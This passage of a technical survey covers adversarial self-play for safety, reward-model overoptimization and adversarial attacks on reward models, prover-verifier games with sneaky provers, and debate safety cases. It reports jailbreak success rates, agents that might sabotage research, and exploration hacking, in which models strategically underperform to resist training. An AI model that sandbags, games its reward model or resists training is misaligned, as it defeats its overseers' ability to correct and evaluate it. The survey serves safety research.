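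The comparison with Self-RedTeam does not isolate the effect of separate models or the new reward either. AdvGame's GRPO version has both, and its results are much closer to Self-RedTeam's on two of the three benchmarks. The compute budgets also differed, since AdvGame could use up to 768 GPU-hours per run, while Self-RedTeam needed roughly 8 to 16 on the same type of GPU.

Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaged weights help, despite lagging behind the current ones, because averaging stops the players from overreacting to each other's latest changes. The researchers also keep the averaged weights as the final model, which may benefit directly from the averaging. With GRPO the effect reversed, and generating data from averaged weights raised attack success on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. Whether a small lag helps or hurts seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

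AdvGame also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered, from 98.8% to 69.9%. DAN attacks still succeeded against the model 42.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% before training. Qwen's answer rate on the same harmless requests fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's larger drop to its weaker attacker, which covered fewer kinds of harmless request.

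### Distance from equilibrium

Benchmark scores cannot show how close these runs came to an equilibrium, because benchmark attacks are not adapted to the new defender. The win rate during training cannot show it either, because it measures the defender only against its current attacker. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's harmlessness rate settled near 100% and suggest that training had approached the region their theorem describes, but a weak attacker would produce the same curve.

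Attacks that adapt to the finished model are more informative, because each one gives a lower bound on what a best-responding attacker could achieve. Against the 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, the success rates of two automated single-turn attacks fell after training from 21.8% and 17.0% to 10.8% and 10.5%, and that of a multi-turn attack fell from 76% to 66%. The multi-turn attack is outside the game the model trained on, which has only one exchange, but the single-turn results show that the defender was still exploitable within that game when its own attacker had almost stopped winning.

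AdvGame's attacker was clearly not weak, since it succeeded on 55.6% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model when given ten tries per request. It succeeded on only 11.3% against the trained defender, so the drop reflects a better defender. Yet the attacker was probably not a best response. Against the Llama defender it succeeded on 9.7% of requests, while TAP, an existing automated attack that also writes readable prompts, succeeded on 12.8%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two attacks had different budgets. GCG, an attack whose prompts need not be readable, succeeded on about a quarter of requests against each defender, but AdvGame does not train against such prompts.

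Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee less in AdvGame than in the zero-sum game. AdvGame's attacker has no incentive to look for every kind of bad answer. A penalty also discourages both players from moving away from their original models, which leaves some probability on every answer the original model could give. Suppose an unsafe answer was originally as likely as a safe one, and its reward is 0.3 lower. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Paulus and colleagues use, the unsafe answer would still be about a twentieth as likely as the safe one at equilibrium.

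Paulus and colleagues prove that a unique equilibrium exists if each player can choose its response to every input independently, as in a lookup table. In their proof, the defender's ideal response can depend on the original request, which the real defender never sees. If the same rewritten prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each, so the defender's target changes whenever the attacker does. Measuring how far a defender is from that target would require training a new attacker against the frozen defender.

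## Reward models and critics that lag behind the policy

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both kept the same judge throughout training. In RLHF, the judge is a reward model that developers can retrain. Each policy update changes the answers the reward model has to score, which changes its best fit. The reward model is then an inner player that can fall behind the policy, just as an attacker can fall behind a defender.

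Let $x$ be the policy and $y$ the reward model, which gives an answer $a$ the score $R_y(a)$. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{R_y(b)-R_y(a)})$. The inner loss is the average error in predicting such choices between answers from the current policy:

$$g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim x}\big[\ell_y(a,b)\big], \qquad \ell_y(a,b) = \log\left(1+e^{R_y(b)-R_y(a)}\right),$$

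where $a$ is the answer the person preferred. If a reward model could represent human preferences exactly and had unlimited data, the same $y$ would be best for every policy and the target would never move. Real reward models have limited capacity and few comparisons, so they fit well only near the answers they trained on.

### An example with answer length

Suppose that a policy can change only the length $x$ of its answers, and that their real quality is $x - x^2/2$. Quality peaks at 0.5 when $x = 1$ and drops below its starting value of 0 once $x$ passes 2. The reward model is a straight line with slope $y$. Comparisons between answers of about length $x$ reveal only whether slightly longer answers are better, so the best fit is the local slope of real quality, $y^*(x) = 1-x$. The policy follows the reward model's slope, and the reward model closes the distance to its best fit at a rate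 $\tau$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \tau\,(1-x-y).$$

At the start $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the reward model fits perfectly.

| Speed $\tau$ of the reward model | Greatest length reached | Real quality at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | No limit | Falls without limit |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Approaches 1 from below | 0.5 |

The policy eventually reaches the right length at any positive speed. At $\tau = 0.1$, though, it first overshoots to more than three times that length, and a developer who stopped training at that point would have a much worse policy than the original.

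The policy in this example uses a plain gradient, which ignores its effect on the reward model. Adding the response term would do harm, because a fully adapted reward model gives the policy a score of $(1-x)x$, which peaks at $x = 1/2$, where the slope is still steep. The value function measures this score, which here is not the quality the developer wants.

### Bilevel versions and the missing term

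With the letters unchanged, the reversed problem of Chakraborty and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, in which the reward model is the outer player, is

$$\min_y\; g(x^*(y), y), \qquad x^*(y) \in \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x}\big[R_y(a)\big].$$

Changing $y$ changes both the predictions and the data, and the gradient has a term for each:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_y \ell_y(a,b)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_y(a,b)\,\nabla_y \log p_{x^*(y)}(a,b)\big],$$

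where $p_{x^*(y)}(a,b)$ is the probability that the optimal policy produces the pair. The usual pipeline keeps only the first term.

To estimate the second term, Chakraborty and colleagues run a few policy steps for each reward update and calculate how the resulting policy responds to the reward. Their convergence proof assumes that the necessary derivatives are known exactly. In their experiments, a simulated teacher designed to make humanlike mistakes compared robot movements. On one task, their policy learned to open a door, while a standard method's policy got stuck after the same amount of training.

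These results support restoring the term, but the objective has a weakness. The second term favors rewards whose optimal policies lead to comparisons that are easy to predict, and a policy can do that without producing anything people like.

Shen and colleagues instead use a penalty method, which minimizes over both models

$$g(x,y) + \lambda\Big(\max_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x'}[R_y(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x}[R_y(a)]\Big),$$

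where the penalty is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable score. The penalty's gradient lowers the reward for answers from the best policy and raises it for answers from the current one. Each update therefore needs an approximately optimal policy for the current reward, which brings back much of the computation of nested optimization. On two of three Atari games, this method earned more true reward than the original RLHF algorithm and came close to training on the true reward. On the third, the two methods ended at a similar level, but the original was less stable.

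Ordinary retraining and the bilevel problem above have different solutions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes them using performative prediction, the theory of models that influence the data they predict. Ordinary retraining looks for a performatively stable reward model, which stays unchanged when refitted to the policy trained against it. The bilevel problem looks for a performatively optimal one, meaning that no other reward model would predict better on the data that model would itself induce. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's answers are not too sensitive to the reward. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different optimal policy.

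### What happens with a frozen reward model

The simplest pipeline fits the reward model once and never updates it, so the inner speed is zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. They then trained a policy against the fixed proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which in this setup is the true quality by definition.

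They measured the policy's movement by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If the best policy has a divergence of 30, further training will have undone all the improvement by about 220.

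Larger proxies and more data reduce the problem, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes. There is no equally simple rule for the amount of data, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is one attempt to provide it. The same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact curve.

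Lag is only part of the explanation. A proxy trained on a few thousand comparisons has errors even on the starting policy's answers, and optimization favors the answers it scores too highly. Retraining on new answers addresses both problems because it updates the data and usually adds to it.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues studied retraining in a similar setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy from the same initial weights. The policy then trained against that proxy for 6,000 reinforcement-learning steps. The researchers ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and varied three parts of the procedure.

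The choice of training data mattered most. Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the highest gold scores, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, worked less well. But all three avoided the worst failure seen with a single round, where the gold score turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200.

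These results help separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. The proxy trained only on the newest data had no more comparisons than the first-round proxy, so its advantage must come from which outputs were compared. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by supplying up to four times as many comparisons. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have been a useful control.

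Combining reward models helped less than pooling the data. With the small proxies, averaging the scores or weights of all earlier models gave no significant improvement over using the latest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score was, by the fourth round, nearly as effective as pooling the data.

Restarting the policy from its original weights in every round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from its previous weights exploited the proxy again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. A better reward model evidently does not guarantee that a policy will unlearn what it learned under an earlier one, partly because long training had left too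 little variety in the policy's answers for it to learn much from them.

Restarting both models and keeping all the data worked best, which is similar to the remedy for warm starts in the earlier line-fitting example. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Label errors cannot explain the remaining over-optimization, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

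### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Ordinary retraining corrects a reward model's mistakes only after the policy has found them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate attacker to find mistakes before policy training begins. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognize bad answers. The attacker maximizes $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from the second model, and $\lambda$ is around 10, as long as $R_1$ exceeds its average for ordinary answers.

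The attacks worked on leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation.

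Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labeled as better, and trains a new reward model from scratch. A second round attacks the new model. After that, the attack stopped working, and policies could train two to three times as long as usual before their quality declined. Their peak quality improved only slightly in the gold-model experiments, so the main benefit was more stable training. The full procedure used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

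Using a new reward model each round and only a small amount of adversarial data kept the procedure stable. More than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them. As with the Go defender, withstanding one attacker is limited evidence of robustness against others.

The automatic labels work because the attacks are extreme. On ordinary answers, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with gold quality (−0.05), while on adversarial answers the correlation was −0.70. If both models overrate the same bad answer, they do not disagree, so the attacker is not rewarded for producing it.

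### Who commits first in a prover-verifier game

Requiring the policy to supply evidence that is easy to check can help a reward model judge its answers. In a prover-verifier game, a capable but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connected such games to alignment and proved that some versions have much better equilibria than others.

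An example shows why the order of commitment matters. The verifier must decide whether a large number is composite. It can multiply but not factor, and 60% of the numbers it sees are composite. The prover can factor and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "composite."

If the verifier commits first, it can demand two factors and check their product. The prover's best response is to supply factors whenever they exist, so the verifier is always right and the prover wins 60% of the time. If the prover commits first, it does better by sending the same message every time. The verifier's best response is then to always answer "composite", which is right 60% of the time and lets the prover win every time. Both outcomes are Stackelberg equilibria, but only the first gives the verifier useful evidence.

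Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, prove a related result for a verifier that judges written solutions. The prover is rewarded for correct, convincing solutions in its helpful role and for incorrect, convincing ones in its sneaky role. If the prover can use any deterministic strategy, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first exists exactly when two conditions can hold together: the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no sneaky prover can make the verifier accept a wrong one. The verifier is the outer player, and the guarantee depends on the sneaky prover having fully responded to it.

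*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalizes these games to several protocols, including ones with more than one prover. It compares the protocols in theory and tests them on a small graph problem and on checking code with language models.

### Alternating rounds of prover and verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with known answers. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against the fixed verifier, often for thousands of steps, using the same weights for both prover roles. Before the next round, both models returned to their initial weights, and only the verifier's data mixture changed.

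This schedule is closer to nested optimization than to one-step alternation because the prover has a long time to respond. The mixture had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and its size stayed constant, so later verifiers did not improve simply from training on more data.

To test the verifiers, the researchers used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful prover. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round four.

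Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

The choice of reward also affected training. The best version gave a fixed penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not its correctness matched the prover's role. A version that put correctness first was closer to the theory but trained worse, and its sneaky provers needed fewer steps in round three than in round one. This is probably because the two roles developed different writing styles, so a verifier could separate their solutions by style and reach a low loss without checking any mathematics.

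In another variant, the closest to ordinary RLHF, a prover with no assigned role maximized the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Its solutions were then added to the verifier's training data for the next round. Over successive rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far, so updating the verifier delayed over-optimization.

The full method also made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the final helpful prover's work about as accurately as the initial model's, even though the final prover solved more problems. That prover was still less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this drop in accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are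 easier to check. It reports stable training and more readable solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves precise measurement with human readers to future work.

### A critic that learns at every step

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) updates both the policy and the critic at every training step instead of training them in rounds. Its method, RARO, uses one language model for both roles. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The critic needs no new human labels because the dataset already records which answer came from the expert.

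RARO's derivation makes the critic the outer player and requires answers from a policy that is already optimal for the current critic. The method uses the current policy's answers instead, which assumes that the policy stays close to optimal as the critic changes. Several features stabilize training, and Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

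| Version | Accuracy on DeepMath problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No option to declare a tie | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason before judging | 35.9 |
| No replay of earlier answers | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of sharing weights is uncertain. The replay buffer, which stores all past answers so that the critic does not forget old mistakes, had the largest effect. The tie option addresses a problem familiar from GANs, where the critic can only guess once the policy's answers match the expert's, and its guesses add noise to the policy's reward. Declaring a tie instead gives both roles a steady partial reward.

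With these features, RARO trained stably enough to compete with training on rewards from a program that checks answers. On a number puzzle where checking is easy, RARO reached 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for training with the checker and 40.7% for imitating expert answers. On DeepMath, with a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO trailed training with the checker by more, 57.5% to 66.2%. Checking those problems is often as hard as solving them, so the larger gap may reflect a less accurate critic.

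The critic is also useful after training. When it used a knockout tournament to pick the best of 16 answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on DeepMath rose to 53.6%. A developer would have to deploy the critic with the model to get this accuracy.

### When new labels repeat old mistakes

Refreshing a critic helps when the labelers, human or otherwise, can recognize the policy's new faults. Human judges, for example, easily spotted most of the answers with gibberish or missing punctuation that some reward models favored.

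In the answer-length example, suppose labelers overvalue length by $bx$. The best-fitting slope becomes $1 + b - x$, and the policy settles at $x = 1 + b$, where real quality is $0.5 - b^2/2$. If $b = 0.5$, quality is 0.375, modestly below the maximum of 0.5. If $b = 1.5$, quality is −0.625, which is worse than before training, even though the reward model fits its labels perfectly. Updating the reward model faster reduces overshoot but doesn't change where the policy settles.

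RARO has a similar limit because its labels record who wrote an answer, not whether it is good. If the policy's answer is better than the expert's but recognizably different, the critic is still rewarded for picking the expert's, and the policy loses reward.

Label errors can also grow as the policy changes. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than they judged the initial model's solutions. A reward model refitted to such judgments would be up to date with the policy but trained on worse labels than the previous reward model. Giving labelers more time or better tools would then help more than refitting the reward model more often.

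## What debate's guarantees assume about training

In debate, an opponent searches an answer for flaws, and the judge only has to settle the narrow point on which the two sides disagree. The argument for trusting a model trained this way assumes that debaters at an equilibrium of the game answer truthfully, and that training brings them close to an equilibrium. If both assumptions are true, the trained model is mostly truthful. Theorists have worked mainly on the first assumption, but the second often failed in simpler games and networks.

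### The safety case and its first claim

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the argument in detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developer resets the datacenter. The case rests on four claims:

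1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

The equilibrium is between whole policies, so the first claim means that neither debater could do much better on average by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this claim into steps and propose evidence for each.

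| Step | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Some pair of models of realistic size is at an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from more training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table |
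| The main way to end up elsewhere is for a model to hold back good strategies | None ("mostly a hunch") |
| The models did not hold back | "Exploration guarantees", which nobody yet knows how to provide |

Diminishing returns are weak evidence that a player has found its best response. In an earlier two-parameter game, both losses were steady while the inner player sat at its worst response, and an opponent that has stopped finding better arguments produces the same flat curve. The fast algorithms help little because they require listing every debating policy in a table, which nobody can do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that debate may converge slowly, because a model may learn things from experience that it cannot argue for step by step. They also have no good evidence that gradient descent would avoid a poor local optimum, and they think nobody can yet make a strong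 safety argument from the sketch.

One proposed way to get an exploration guarantee is to freeze the first debater, Alice, and train her opponent, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward barely falls, she was probably close to her equilibrium play. The size of the fall is a lower bound on her exploitability. But if Bob avoided certain rebuttals during the original training, he may avoid them in the test too.

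### Training that continues during deployment

Debaters may meet unfamiliar questions after training, and a model might behave well only while training lasts. The third claim therefore relies on online training, in which debates check every answer and action during deployment and the developer updates the models every $m$ steps. This suits low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited harm. If one decision can cost at most $c$, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total shortfall from an aligned system over $T$ decisions would grow as

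$$c\,m\sqrt{T} + c\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With $m = 100$, the first term averages $0.1c$ per decision over a million decisions and $0.01c$ over a hundred million. The second term stays at $c\,\varepsilon'$ per decision however long the system runs. Online training can adapt the models to new questions, but it can't remove errors left over from the original training. If Bob was too weak to expose a certain kind of false answer at the end of that training, he will probably fail to expose it in deployment too. New questions also move both debaters' best responses, so the tracking problem continues throughout deployment.

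### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even with ideal step sizes, Bob's best response may take too much computation to find. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it using prime numbers.

Suppose that Alice claims a number is prime, but it is the product of two large random primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose an interval to dispute, and Alice then divides that interval in the same way. If the number has 600 digits, the debate lasts about 600 rounds, and Bob would find a given factor by choosing at random once in $10^{600}$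 debates. He therefore almost always loses, even though he knows that Alice is lying.

Bob has an unbeatable reply to Alice, so her value function is terrible if he may use unlimited computation. But the Bobs that training could produce can hardly exploit her. A developer who trained Bob to convergence would find no tracking error within that class of models, yet Alice would keep winning with a false answer. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, avoids this problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can check, but it loses the efficiency of examining only one branch.

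### Moves that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model strategically avoids certain moves during training so that training won't reinforce them. If Bob uses a winning rebuttal in one debate out of a million, a batch of 16 debates on the same question contains it about once in 62,500 batches. Unlike factoring a huge number, giving the rebuttal may be well within Bob's ability, but training gets almost no signal from it.

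In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can resist training this way. They fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on selected biology and coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost performance. Some of the models kept scoring low on the selected tasks, in one case for more than 500 steps, and some still learned normally in other contexts. A model that was only prompted to underperform on one coding benchmark recovered within 100 steps. Resistance was harder on tasks with graded scores, because varied attempts earned different rewards and gave training something to reinforce. A debate that ends in a simple win or loss lacks this protection against resistance.

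The researchers had trained those models to resist, so the results show that models can resist training, but not that they tend to. Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models without this fine-tuning. Exploration hacking was rare when the prompt revealed only that the model was in training. When the prompt added more information, a motive and a suggested strategy, some models reasoned explicitly about avoiding updates, and the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro fell by up to 58 percentage points. In another test, 12 models could find similar information in files. An AI judge classified 17.9% to 23.3% of their responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it.

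Fine-tuning on good examples restored the suppressed abilities within 10 to about 100 steps, because a model doesn't have to discover behavior that a developer demonstrates. In the coding experiment, a smaller model supplied the examples. For debate, the examples would have to be winning rebuttals, and a developer may have none for questions that neither people nor weaker models can answer.

### What each kind of equilibrium requires

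Debate theorists use several solution concepts, which place different demands on training.

| Solution concept | Condition | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither player gains by changing alone | Each player near its best response to the other |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice leading | Alice's policy is best for her once Bob has responded to it | Bob near his best response to every policy that Alice might adopt |
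| Dominant strategies | Honest play is best whatever the opponent does | Each player finds one strategy that never needs revising |
| Correlated equilibrium | Over the record of play, no player would gain by replacing one move with another wherever it occurs | Low internal regret for both players |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Over the record of play, no player would gain by using a single fixed move throughout | Low external regret for both players |

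### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address obfuscation by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if his later estimates move in the direction she predicted and loses if they move the other way. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

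Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about 0.01. Her reward is therefore tiny. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

This approach works for arguments that don't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For example, suppose a conclusion holds when most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning it takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so $\rho = 4$. If the conclusion needs all of $q$ subclaims to be true,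 one error anywhere overturns it, and $\rho = q$. Without stability, Bob could spread a large error so thinly over the subclaims that an honest Alice would earn almost nothing by challenging him. Alice then loses even with a correct argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false answers through. (A revision of July 2026 corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

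The main result about training concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice, the outer player, leads and Bob is the inner player. Suppose debates have $d$ levels of subclaims, and some available Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that arises in a stable argument. If both players are within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of their best payoffs, Alice answers correctly more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the time. For $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and 95% accuracy, each player can fall short by at most $0.01/256$, or about 0.00004, in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The theorem doesn't apply if Bob is 0.01 short of his best response, which is about 250 times the permitted shortfall, even though he might look fully trained. The conditions on the arguments must also hold for all but about 0.004% of questions.

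The theorem does not show that gradient updates get this close. For any fixed Alice, its proof constructs a suitable Bob through a hypothetical run of gradient descent. Each step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. The construction proves that a Bob not too much larger than Alice exists, but the bound on his size grows rapidly with the number of subclaims and the required precision. The proof also has to construct a new Bob whenever Alice changes.

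Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, and suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded. That check works only if Bob has kept up with Alice, because she can earn a high payoff with false answers when he lags. In the earlier examples, the recorded loss similarly looked good while the value function was poor.

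### Honesty against every opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that handles the same class of stable arguments without requiring Bob to adapt to Alice. Alice gives subclaims and her answer to each. Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds the limit $\rho$. Otherwise he picks the next subclaim to examine at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. In the example of the studies, he picks a supporting study at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies don't support it as she claims, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that doesn't.

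Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, which is 1 in 64 for $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the debate can be repeated and her answer rejected if she loses even once. About 293 repetitions catch a false answer 99% of the time. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee is an average over questions. Li and colleagues also prove that checking such arguments generally takes on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments if the judge is a black box.

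In debate's guarantees, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Such a strategy depends much less on how well the opponent is trained. Bob's best response stays the same when Alice's strategy changes, so his updates don't have to track a moving target, and an honest Alice does well even if Bob is badly trained. Li and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is far more stable and tractable in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but they offer no proof or experiment with gradient updates.

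There is reason for doubt, because in a single debate Bob's prescribed strategy is not the best reply to every Alice. Suppose Alice says that 12 of 18 studies support a claim, but three of those 12 do not, and she always lists those three first. Bob's prescribed strategy of checking one of the 12 at random catches her a quarter of the time, while always checking the first catches her every time. Gradient updates would therefore push Bob towards always checking the first study until Alice learned to put the false ones elsewhere, and the players could end up in a cycle. With many repetitions per question, both of Bob's strategies win almost every time, so the reward gives him little reason to prefer the prescribed one.

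A developer could avoid this by not training Bob. If Alice's argument has an explicit rule for combining subclaims, an ordinary program can do Bob's calculation and sampling, so there is no inner player to fall behind or hold back. Alice must still learn to be honest. With the numbers above, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest one may win as many as 98.4%, so a single debate gives her only a weak incentive to become honest. Repeating the debate strengthens the incentive but multiplies the computation. Alice must also discover an argument that is both correct and stable, and she could avoid exploring such arguments, just as a trained Bob could avoid exploring rebuttals.

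### Regret and the best-response oracle

Low regret also leads to an equilibrium, without either player having to know the other's strategy. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this for games with as many possible moves as there are statements in a language. If both players have low external regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low internal regret leads to the stronger condition of a correlated equilibrium. Debate is normally zero-sum, so low external regret is enough for the players' average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee that the final models do.

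With $N$ possible moves, average regret after $T$ rounds shrinks as $\sqrt{\ln N / T}$. If a statement is 1,000 bits long, $N$ is $2^{1000}$, but reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes only about 277,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This efficiency depends on an oracle that adds random noise to the payoffs and instantly returns the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. The noise is necessary because no efficient method using exact best replies can guarantee a total regret much below $\sqrt{N}$.

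Such an oracle has already solved the inner problem, and Chen and colleagues do not show that gradient updates can replace it. They prompted GPT-3.5 to debate 100 reading-comprehension questions. Adding randomness to the debaters' answers and to the feedback they received helped the judge choose correctly more often, but neither debater was learning.

### Debaters that must learn the judge's standards

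Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't find it. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge evaluates arguments, and they see only the verdict in each round, not the true answer.

One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The first argument always makes the judge give the true answer. With the second, the opponent's reply decides the verdict. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and tries another when it loses. The opponent tries to minimize its worst-case losses, but in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy counts as optimal. It may therefore choose replies that let false answers win. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the false answer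 and the second argument, wins, and never changes. On average, the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, even though the proposer's expected total losses are at most 1.5 rounds.

Judging the opponent by its regret fixes this example. Call a round irrefutable if the proposer gives the true answer with an argument that no reply can defeat. The opponent's regret is the number of rounds it loses minus the number of irrefutable ones. Since exactly one debater loses each round and irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes,

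$$\text{mistakes} \;\le\; \text{proposer's regret} + \text{opponent's regret}.$$

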